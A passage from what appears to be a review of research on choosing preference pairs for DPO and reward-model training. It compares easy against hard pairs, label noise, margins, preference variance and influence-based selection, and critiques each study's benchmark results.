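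Qi and colleagues used four datasets. SHP has 385,000 pairs with human labels, while RLHFlow (100,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and UltraFeedback (61,000) have labels from automated raters. From each dataset, they kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps and trained reward models on these subsets, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Separately, they ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only been through SFT.

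The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, with GPT-4o as judge, and the reward models' total score on RewardBench. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Win rate: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | RewardBench: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
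| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

In the DPO runs, the hardest tenth clearly beat the full collection on Skywork and RLHFlow and tied with it on the other two datasets. But on Skywork, the random tenth also beat the full collection, by 1.5 points, so the full run is a weak baseline there. Both runs used the same training recipe, which may suit 7,700 pairs better than 77,000.

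Training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave a win rate 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random tenth. Tulu 3's win rate was 2.6% before DPO, so the random tenth produced 91% to 95% of the improvement that the hardest tenth did. With 805 test questions, a win rate around 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. The gain is probably real, because some of that error cancels when two models answer the same questions, and the hardest tenth did better on all four collections. But the gain is small, and Qi and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

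For reward models, the hardest tenth has a bigger advantage over random selection, 1.3 to 4.0 points, but it beat the full collection only on SHP. Qi and colleagues write that their method beats the full collection in over 67.5% of cases, but it did so in only 11 of 20 reward-model comparisons (55%) across the totals and the four skills. On a fifth collection, which contains human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, the hardest tenth scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full collection.

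The gains came mostly from RewardBench's hard chat pairs. On these, models trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork scored 77.9%, compared with 64.3% for a random tenth and 68.9% for all pairs. Reasoning scores fell, which makes the filter a poor choice for developers who care about reasoning. On Skywork, they dropped from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the hardest tenth. Most of this loss came from discarding 90% of the data, since training on a random tenth gave 63.4%. On RLHFlow, most of the loss came from selecting hard pairs. Reasoning scores there were 77.2% with all pairs, 75.6% with a random tenth and 69.9% with the hardest tenth.

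The pairs Qi and colleagues kept were somewhat longer than average, so they checked whether they were just selecting long responses. Training on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave a RewardBench total of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the hardest pairs. Length could explain about a quarter of the hardest pairs' gain over random pairs.

They also varied the share of SHP pairs that they kept:

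| Share of SHP kept, hardest first | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench total (%) | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The line is almost flat from 10% upwards, which again suggests that SHP contains far more pairs than this reward model needs. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop at 5%, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as in the Skywork subset that gave 75.9%.

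More likely, the hardest 5% contains too many bad labels, since the ranking puts pairs with negative gaps first. If many of those labels are wrong, a reward model trained only on that 5% would learn many wrong preferences, and adding the next 5% would dilute the errors. Qi and colleagues don't report how many of the selected pairs have negative gaps, or how well a model trained on a random 5% performs. Selecting the pairs with gaps closest to zero, and leaving out those with negative gaps, would be a cleaner test of their argument that a model learns most where it is unsure.

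### Removing the hardest half

Gao and colleagues found that models learned examples in a consistent order across 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so a pair's difficulty is not specific to one run. But the consistent order doesn't explain why a pair is difficult, since models would also learn a mislabeled pair late in every run.

Their main experiment used Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all after SFT, with two collections: UltraFeedback and the 7,000 pairs of Argilla. They trained each model in three ways:

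- on all pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO
- on all pairs in order of validation loss, from easy to difficult
- on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla, in random order

The researchers ran each version with three seeds and tested checkpoints during training. The reward model ArmoRM judged the models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 questions against GPT-4-Turbo's.

In the sorted runs, models improved while they trained on the easy pairs and got worse once they reached the difficult ones. Across the four models on UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs rather than from the order. The random-order run is a rough control for dataset size, because halfway through it the model has seen a random half of the data. Gao and colleagues tuned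 the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two versions, which if anything favours ordinary DPO.

Selective DPO applies this finding by training on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest validation loss, starting with the easiest pairs and ending with the most difficult. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on all pairs.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
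|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

These gains are much larger than the 1 point that Qi and colleagues got from hard pairs, but they probably overstate the effect of selection. Gao and colleagues copied the DPO figures from an earlier paper and tuned Selective DPO themselves, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up. They also chose to keep 50% after seeing results on the same 805 questions, although with a different judge. Raw win rates rose by 16.4 and 9.8 points, while length-controlled win rates rose by 12.0 and 6.7, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses.

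Gao and colleagues reran WPO, a variant of DPO that keeps all the pairs, on Llama 3 8B with a tuned learning rate. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.1%, only 1.8 points below Selective DPO. When they trained Selective DPO with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, it reached 21.1%, 2 points below WPO.

Removing difficult pairs also cost the models some mathematics. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, Mistral 7B scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and just 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of that is a matter of form, since the model often reached the right number but gave it in a conversational sentence instead of the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models were less affected, though all of them scored lower than with ordinary DPO, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points.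 Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth did badly on reasoning as well, so neither end of the ranking seems to be enough for it. (MixDPO, a later method, keeps the difficult pairs and changes how the model trains on them.)

Win rates also dropped when Gao and colleagues kept so small a share of the pairs that only the easiest remained.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with one that they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. SDPO did no better than random selection in length-controlled win rate on any of the four collections. This is weak evidence about Selective DPO, because Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by the validation loss of six extra models. Qi and colleagues also gave SDPO only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues keep half.

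### Wrong labels or too little capacity?

Gao and colleagues believe that difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. Another possible explanation is that many of these pairs are mislabeled. The researchers tested this and two other explanations with Mistral 7B on Argilla.

The test for wrong labels reversed every label in the hardest 40% of pairs, so it can't rule out harm from a mislabelled minority of those pairs.

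Their experiments on UltraFeedback are a better test. Reversing only the labels that contradicted ArmoRM's scores raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B. Label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had only a 60% chance of being right, gave 15.2% and 17.7%. Neither method came close to Selective DPO, so label errors that ArmoRM can detect are probably not the main problem. But ArmoRM will have missed some errors. Performance also fell further on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla collection, as we would expect if wrong labels caused part of the drop.

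Another possibility is that difficult pairs are a different kind of text, and that a model forgets what it learned from the easy pairs when it moves on to the difficult ones. Gao and colleagues therefore mixed some randomly drawn pairs into every batch of the sorted run so the model kept seeing both kinds, but this didn't help.

But mixing can't help if the easy and hard pairs contradict each other, and the examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that some do. In each of the three easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excited toddler, with giggles and bounces. In one of the three hardest, which asks about World Cup tickets, the chosen response begins "Oh my gosh!" and gushes for a paragraph, while the rejected response is the single word "Yes." The hard pair therefore trains the model to adopt a breathless style that the easy pairs train it to avoid.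 Gao and colleagues also noticed this reversal and list it as a distribution shift. These few examples can't show how common it is, but a model that learned both preferences in turn would get worse near the end of training, whatever its size.

Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented the decline nor delayed it, so badly chosen training settings are an unlikely cause.

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing model sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla, with ten runs each, going from easy to difficult pairs. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the most useful share of the data. The peak was at 64% for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. It isn't obvious how wrong labels alone would explain why larger models benefit from more of the pairs,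 since a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size.

A larger model could learn more of the correctly labelled hard pairs, which would then move down the difficulty ranking and leave the wrong labels concentrated at the top. The easiest 81% of pairs in a large model's ranking could then be as clean as the easiest 64% in a small model's. The evidence is also fairly thin, because it comes from one family of models and one dataset, in which the difference between 64% and 81% is about 1,200 pairs. Model capacity and wrong labels may well both contribute to the difference.

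The best order for training pairs depends partly on the model. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in an order set by 3-billion-parameter models, it improved, but less than when it was trained in its own order.

### Easy pairs when the labels can be trusted

None of these experiments can fully separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones, because nobody knows which labels in the datasets are wrong. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the scores of a reward model, called the oracle, as the truth. A label is then correct if it agrees with the oracle, and a pair is hard if its two responses have nearly equal scores.

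One study compared easy and hard pairs in reward model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. Easier pairs gave consistently better results, particularly with smaller base models, and kept this advantage when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

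If this holds up, models learn less from hard pairs even when the labels are correct, which suggests that mislabelling isn't the only problem with them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' findings, although the two groups measure difficulty differently. However, it appears to be public only as a conference abstract, which gives no model sizes, datasets or win rates. The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with a random 20% of the data. In Qi and colleagues' DPO runs, a random tenth of Skywork beat the full collection, so matching a full dataset with a fifth of it is not impressive by itself. The direct comparison between easy and hard pairs doesn't have this weakness. Wibisono and colleagues also report a fivefold cut in training cost, but this simply reflects training on a fifth of the data. It presumably leaves out scoring every pair with an oracle, which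 real developers don't have.

Two other papers recommend pairs with clear differences. Lin and colleagues got better-aligned models from reward models trained on pairs with large reward differences. *Less is More* (2025) proposes selecting DPO pairs with the widest margins, arguing that noisy data causes "parameter shrinkage".

A model trained on noisy pairs learns preferences that are too weak. If the true reward difference between two responses is 4, the better one wins 98% of the time. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers this to 79%, and a model that fits those labels perfectly will estimate the difference as 1.3. If the errors are concentrated among close pairs, keeping only pairs with wide margins removes many of the errors. Reward models make errors too, so *Less is More* combines external margins with implicit reward gaps into a single estimate of how likely the chosen response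 is to be better.

### Hard prompts

A prompt can be hard even if the two responses to it are easy to tell apart. Xiao, Kim and colleagues studied hard prompts in self-play training, in which the model writes its own training data. The model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was used as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A prompt counted as hard if the model's responses to it had a low average score.

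They ran DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, and then on equally large random samples of the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three samples for the easier prompts.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

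Hard prompts helped every model, but they helped Tulu only about half as much as easier ones did. Llama 3.1 Instruct gained nearly the same from both. Xiao, Kim and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater capacity. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same 8-billion-parameter base model and differ in their later training, so "capacity" can't mean size here, the way it does in Gao and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models. Better training may therefore enable a model to use hard prompts without more parameters.

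None of three attempts to make hard prompts more useful to Tulu noticeably raised its length-controlled win rate above the 34.4% it reached with ordinary training on all prompts.

- Training from easy to hard prompts gave 33.8%.
- Choosing the best of 20 responses instead of 5 gave 33.6% when they did this for the hardest 20% of prompts, and 33.2% for the hardest 40%.
- Taking the chosen responses from Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, gave 34.4% for the hardest 20% and 26.1% for the hardest 40%.

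Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The three samples of easier prompts, which differed only in the random draw, gave Tulu win rates from 28.2% to 30.8%. Only the drop to 26.1% is clearly outside that range.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that poor chosen responses can't be what makes hard prompts less useful, since better ones didn't help. The better responses came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Tulu would be unlikely to write such responses itself, and learning to imitate them may cause other problems. Tulu's answers were also about a quarter longer after the run that scored 26.1% than after ordinary training, and the length correction penalises longer answers.

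Removing the hardest prompts worked better than removing the same number at random. Tulu's length-controlled win rate rose from 34.4% to 36.9% without the hardest 30% of prompts, but fell to 33.5% without a random 30%. The benefit for Tulu grew until the hardest 30% were removed, then shrank as more were removed. For Mistral, removing the hardest half raised the win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%, while removing a random half raised it to only 29.3%.

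Xiao, Kim and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to decide how many prompts to remove, which inflates the gains on that benchmark. On Arena-Hard, removing hard prompts beat training on the full set by only 0.6 points for Tulu and 0.5 for Mistral, though it beat removing random prompts by 3.6 and 1.3 points. The safer conclusion is that developers can drop many hard prompts without hurting performance, and save training time. Measuring difficulty offsets part of that saving, because it takes ten responses per prompt, while building the pairs takes only five.

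### The widest margin does not make the best pair

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that making pairs as easy as possible does not reliably improve a model. In self-play, a developer can make very easy pairs by having the model write hundreds of responses to a prompt and pairing the best with the worst. They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a base version that had been through SFT only and in the publisher's instruct version. As they raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, best-against-worst pairs brought no steady improvement, and Llama 3 Instruct got worse.

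To find out which pairs work, Xiao, Ye and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) above and below it. Seven responses can form 21 pairs. They built a dataset from each kind of pair and trained all four models on each dataset, which makes 84 trained models.

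The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the best response was always the chosen one. The margin is widest in the first column and narrowest in the last.

| Rejected response | Worst of 200 | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 16.8% | 19.1% | 18.6% | 17.8% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 25.9% |
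| Mistral 7B base | 15.9% | 19.6% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 16.1% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% | 23.3% | 19.8% |

Very close pairs did worst by a wide margin, in line with the other evidence against hard pairs. But for all four models, training worked best when the rejected response was poor but not the worst. Replacing the worst response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ added 0.7 to 5.0 points.

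The training losses may explain this result. Pairs of the best and worst responses had the lowest loss, so the models quickly learned to tell them apart. DPO gives such pairs little weight once the model has learned them. Xiao, Ye and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also fail in an obvious way that the model rarely repeats, so learning to avoid it would help little. When the best response was paired with the one at $\mu+2\sigma$, the loss hardly fell, which suggests that the models could not tell the two apart.

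Their results also show that the quality of the chosen response matters apart from the margin. With the margin fixed at $2\sigma$, Llama 3 Instruct reached 38.8% when the chosen and rejected responses were at $\mu$ and $\mu-2\sigma$, 43.7% when they were at $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu-\sigma$, and 47.8% when they were at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu$. Raising both responses by $2\sigma$ therefore added 9 points. Doubling the margin of the highest pair, by lowering its rejected response to $\mu-2\sigma$, added only another 0.4. Both base models also did best with the highest of the three pairs, while Mistral Instruct did best with the middle one.

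In a ready-made collection, pairs with wide margins will tend to have better chosen responses than pairs with narrow ones, because a response needs a high score to be far above another. Filtering for wide margins therefore also selects for good chosen responses, so some of the benefit that researchers attribute to easy pairs may come from response quality. Separating the two effects requires comparing pairs whose chosen responses are equally good. The table above does this by keeping the chosen response fixed, and there Llama 3 Instruct did almost equally well with any rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$.

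Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend using the best of as many samples as developers can generate as the chosen response, but the worst of only five as the rejected one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about $2.7\sigma$ below. With this rule, the models kept improving as the number of samples grew.

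## Why do the experiments disagree?

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. A pair of responses can be easy for the rater who labels it and still hard for the model that trains on it, so studies that recommend pairs that raters find clear and studies that recommend pairs the model is unsure about can both be right.

That doesn't explain the sharpest conflict, between Qi and colleagues, who keep the pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps, and Gao and colleagues, who discard the pairs with the highest validation loss. A single model would rank pairs in the same order of difficulty by either measure, so if their scoring models broadly agree, one group trains on the pairs the other discards. Something else must explain the conflict: which model does the scoring, how much data and how many wrong labels remain after filtering, or which qualities the tests score highly.

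Three more studies help separate these explanations. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a rater's margin with the model's own. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts instead of pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how training on one pair changes a model's loss on others.

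| Study | What it keeps | What does the scoring | Treatment of wrong labels | Share kept | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps | A ready-made 8B model | Puts pairs with negative gaps first | 10% | AlpacaEval 2, RewardBench |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs with the lowest validation loss | Copies of the model to be trained, after DPO on half the data | Drops pairs whose labels the copies dispute | 50–60% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
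| Lin and colleagues | Pairs with the largest score differences | A reward model trained on the same pairs | Keeps large differences in either direction | 40–90% | GPT-4's verdicts on 512 prompts |
| Xiao, Kim and colleagues | Prompts that the model answers well | A reward model, on the model's own answers | Takes its labels from the reward model, errors included | 50–70% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
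| Huang and colleagues | Pairs with large explicit and small implicit margins | A reward model and the model to be trained | Ranks a pair low if the two strongly disagree | 40% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts whose responses differ clearly | A reward model, on sampled responses | Avoids near-ties, where errors are likeliest | 10% or 50% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs with moderate influence | The model in training and a copy trained on validation pairs | Drops pairs that work against the validation pairs | 50–64% | Win rates, loss on held-out pairs |

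Any two rows differ in several columns at once, so the best evidence comes from comparisons within a study.

### Clear to the rater, new to the model

Before Huang and colleagues' work, some researchers had reported gains from selecting pairs with large explicit margins, and others from selecting pairs with small implicit margins. These two rules often conflict. When both margins are large, the explicit rule keeps the pair and the implicit rule drops it, and the reverse happens when both are small.

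Their way out starts from the algebra of DPO. In a perfectly trained model, the implicit reward gap equals the difference between the true rewards. The distance a model still has to go on a pair is therefore roughly the rater's margin minus the model's own, which Huang and colleagues call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |M| - |\Delta|$$

Here $M$ is the explicit margin from a reward model and $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap in the model about to be trained.

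In pair C from the savings example, one response says that the debt will grow to 15,036.30 euros and the other says 15,063.30. A rater who can do the sum might score the right answer 6 points higher, while the model's implicit rewards might favour it by only 0.3. The rater would find the pair easy, but the model would give the right answer only a 57% chance of being the better one. The alignment potential would be 6 − 0.3 = 5.7. If training raised the model's margin to 5.5, the potential would fall to 0.5 and the model would have little left to learn from the pair.

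Here is how the three rules treat that pair and three others, with invented margins:

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Explicit rule | Implicit rule | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, not yet learned | 6 | 0.3 | Keep | Keep | 5.7 |
| Clear, already learned | 6 | 5.5 | Keep | Drop | 0.5 |
| Close, model unsure | 0.4 | 0.3 | Drop | Keep | 0.1 |
| Close, model confident | 0.4 | 5.5 | Drop | Drop | −5.1 |

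Huang and colleagues tested the rules on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, keeping 40% of the pairs (about 24,000) with each rule. Selecting by alignment potential beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. They report that selecting for large explicit margins or for small implicit margins also helped, but less. Because both of these rules worked on the same data and models, this is the best evidence that the two camps are partly describing different properties of a pair.

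The gains were less consistent in a second experiment, where models wrote new prompts and responses. Each model trained on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 extra pairs. The extra pairs came either from more UltraFeedback prompts or from the model's rewritten prompts, selected by alignment potential or by explicit margin. With DPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate was almost the same with alignment potential (42.8%) as with the ordinary extra prompts (42.7%). With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, the rates were 43.8% and 35.8%. For Gemma, the advantage of alignment potential was about 1 point or less with both methods.

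Even the studies that use implicit rewards measure different things. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's instead, which is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. The gap in this reward reflects which response the model would more readily write. Qi and colleagues' gap reflects how far preference training has moved a model towards one response and away from the other. A fluent but wrong answer could score well above the other response on the first measure and below it on the second.

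Alignment potential also doesn't distinguish pairs the model hasn't learned yet from pairs it can't learn. If the model in the example can't compute compound interest, pair C may keep its potential of 5.7 however long the model trains. Gao and colleagues believe that pairs like this do harm. Developers also have to tune $\beta$, because the ranking depends only on the explicit margin when $\beta$ is very small and only on the implicit margin when it is very large.

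### Prompts with a clear winner

Guo and colleagues also argue that the best training data produces large gradients, as Qi and colleagues do, yet they end up recommending clear preferences. They sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and turn each pair of scores into a probability $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. The preference variance of the prompt is

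$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of responses. The average probability is always ½, since each pair counts once in each direction. Despite the name, a high variance doesn't mean that raters disagree. If every pair of responses is close to 50:50, the variance is close to 0. If every pair splits 90:10, it is 0.16, and the maximum is 0.25. Guo and colleagues give the example of "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model gives much the same answer every time. A request for help with hacking a computer can produce anything from a refusal to full instructions, so it has a high variance.

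According to one theorem, the gradient from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from the implicit rewards of the model in training. This can't hold as stated for ordinary DPO, because every implicit reward is 0 at the start and so is every variance, which would mean that DPO could never begin to learn. A second theorem calculates the variance from the external reward model instead, but adds an error term that grows with the disagreement between the external and implicit rewards. Early in training, that term could easily be larger than any possible variance.

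A simpler argument supports the same advice. When a share $q$ of labels favours one response and the model predicts $p$, the average push on the model is $q - p$. An untrained DPO model predicts ½ for every pair, so the average push is $q - ½$, and preference variance is the mean square of this quantity. Qi and colleagues consider the weight of a single label, which is high whenever the model is unsure, whereas preference variance accounts for labels that would cancel out. Pair C scores high on both measures because the model is unsure but the raters agree.

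Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on the half of prompts with the highest variance, pairing the best-scoring and worst-scoring responses to each prompt. In four combinations of model and dataset, this training beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate. Training on the half with the lowest variance did only 0.1 to 0.9 points worse than training on the random half, so near-ties were less useful but not harmful.

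Selecting by preference variance also beat selecting by reward gap, the difference in reward between the best and worst responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on Llama. A single bad answer can create a large gap. If five responses score 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10, the gap is 10, but six of the ten pairs are ties, and the preference variance is only 0.10. Five responses spread evenly from 0 to 10 have the same gap and a preference variance of 0.22. Guo and colleagues say the advantage over reward gap widens with their weakest reward model, which has 1 billion parameters, but their figures show the largest advantage with the 3-billion-parameter model.

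### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

Qi and colleagues say their selection method doesn't depend on the model being trained, so developers can score a dataset once and reuse the scores. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

Their method builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model's performance would change if one training example were missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be far too expensive. Instead, they compare two gradients:

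$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

The first is the gradient of the loss on a set of validation pairs, and the second is the gradient of the loss on training pair $d$. If they point the same way, a training step on $d$ also lowers the validation loss. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises it. (The full formula also involves the curvature of the loss, which Zhang and colleagues leave out, as many researchers do, because it is too expensive to compute.)

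They applied this to two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. After running DPO on all the training pairs, they split those pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately.

Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse, and their average implicit reward gap on test pairs fell below zero. The highest third looked good at first, but the test loss later rose while the average gap kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, with the model becoming extremely sure of some pairs and worse on many others. Only the middle third improved the models steadily, so their truncated influence function keeps pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper threshold.

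These results count against the theory that models learn the most from pairs with small gaps. Influence rose with the implicit reward gap (correlation 0.67 on Llama), so the pairs with the smallest gaps tended to fall in the harmful third. DPO gives their gradients a large weight, but many of those gradients evidently point in an unhelpful direction. The models had also already trained on these pairs, so a gap that was still small or negative marked a pair that the model had not learned well.

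Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for the 1-billion-parameter model on one high-end H100 processor. Zhang and colleagues approximate influence with two scores, the implicit reward gap and the difference between a pair's loss in the current model and its loss in a copy trained on the validation pairs. Computing both scores took about 5 minutes, and the pairs they selected overlapped with the influence-based selection by 70–78%. They report that training on 50–64% of the data, selected with this method, gave win rates 13.58% higher on average than training on all the data. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the gain came from selecting good pairs or from using fewer pairs.

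Influence depends on the model by definition, since both gradients in the formula come from it, but in practice the scoring model may not need to match the trained model closely. In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 2B on subsets of Skywork selected by different scoring models. If a close match mattered a lot, the subset selected by Gemma 2 2B itself should have worked best. It gave a RewardBench total of 74.9%, compared with 75.9% for the subset selected by an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 75.0% for Tulu's. Gao and colleagues saw only a moderate loss when a 3-billion-parameter model set the training order for a 7-billion-parameter one.

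Both positions can be true, because a pair can be among the harder ones for several models yet help only some of them. According to the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, a pair three-quarters of the way up the difficulty ranking is too hard to benefit a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but still benefits the 14-billion-parameter one. If one model scores the difficulty and another is trained, the mismatch therefore probably shifts the best cut-off more than it changes the ranking. It is unlikely to explain why one group does best with the easiest pairs and another with the hardest.

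### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a selection rule can favor errors. In one pair from their experimental data, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the language model's margin favored the right answer by 5.5. Subtracting the language model's signed margin from the reward model's gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average. A rule that selected pairs only by the size of this difference would give this pair high priority for training.

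The absolute values in alignment potential prevent this by giving the pair a score of 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the top 10% of pairs under each rule, and its judgments matched the labels noticeably more often for the pairs selected with absolute values.

The absolute values that provide this protection also hide pairs where the model is confidently wrong and disagrees strongly with a rater who knows better. The two margins alone can't be used to tell whether the model or the rater is right.

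Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −5.5 would go to the top of their list, whereas the other methods that use the model's own judgment would tend to drop it or rank it low. This difference fits the poor results that Qi and colleagues got from the hardest 5% of SHP. But it should make hard pairs look worse in their experiments, and they are the ones who found a benefit, so wrong labels could explain why their gain was so small but not why they found one.

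Wrong labels also don't fully explain why hard pairs fail in other experiments. Gao and colleagues found that correcting labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores barely helped, and Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs worked better even when labels were correct by definition.

### How much of the data remains

Qi and colleagues keep the hardest 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues keep the easiest 50% or more. The share kept matters, because both groups got worse results when they removed too many pairs. But it can't explain the disagreement by itself, since the hardest tenth of a ranking doesn't overlap with its easiest half.

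The share of data selected does affect how much a selection rule can improve on random selection. A random tenth gave Qi and colleagues more than 90% of the improvement that their selected tenth gave, which left little room for any rule to do better. Their result is best read as a small advantage for hard pairs in collections with a lot of redundancy, much smaller than the gains that Gao and colleagues report in the opposite direction.

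The direct comparison between the two methods doesn't help much. The "SDPO" baseline uses a different selection rule from Selective DPO and only 10% of the pairs, so it doesn't test Gao and colleagues' method at its recommended setting, and may not test it at all. The baseline also worked better for training reward models than for training language models, beating random selection in RewardBench total on all four collections by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

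The most striking result in Guo and colleagues' paper has a similar gap, because it lacks a comparison with a random 10% of prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the original UltraFeedback pairs for the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.8% to 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all the pairs, and the Arena-Hard score was 30.3%, compared with 28.8%. Without the random baseline, we can't tell how much of this came from preference variance. They present the experiment as a simulation of saving human labels, although the ratings in UltraFeedback come from language models. The method could still save human labels, because measuring preference variance requires only sampled responses and a reward model. A developer could choose the prompts first and pay people to compare responses only for those.

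### Easy training and hard tests

Most of these studies evaluate language models with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure the average quality of a model's answers across many kinds of request. If hard pairs mainly improve judgment in close cases, most of the benefit might not show up in these averages.

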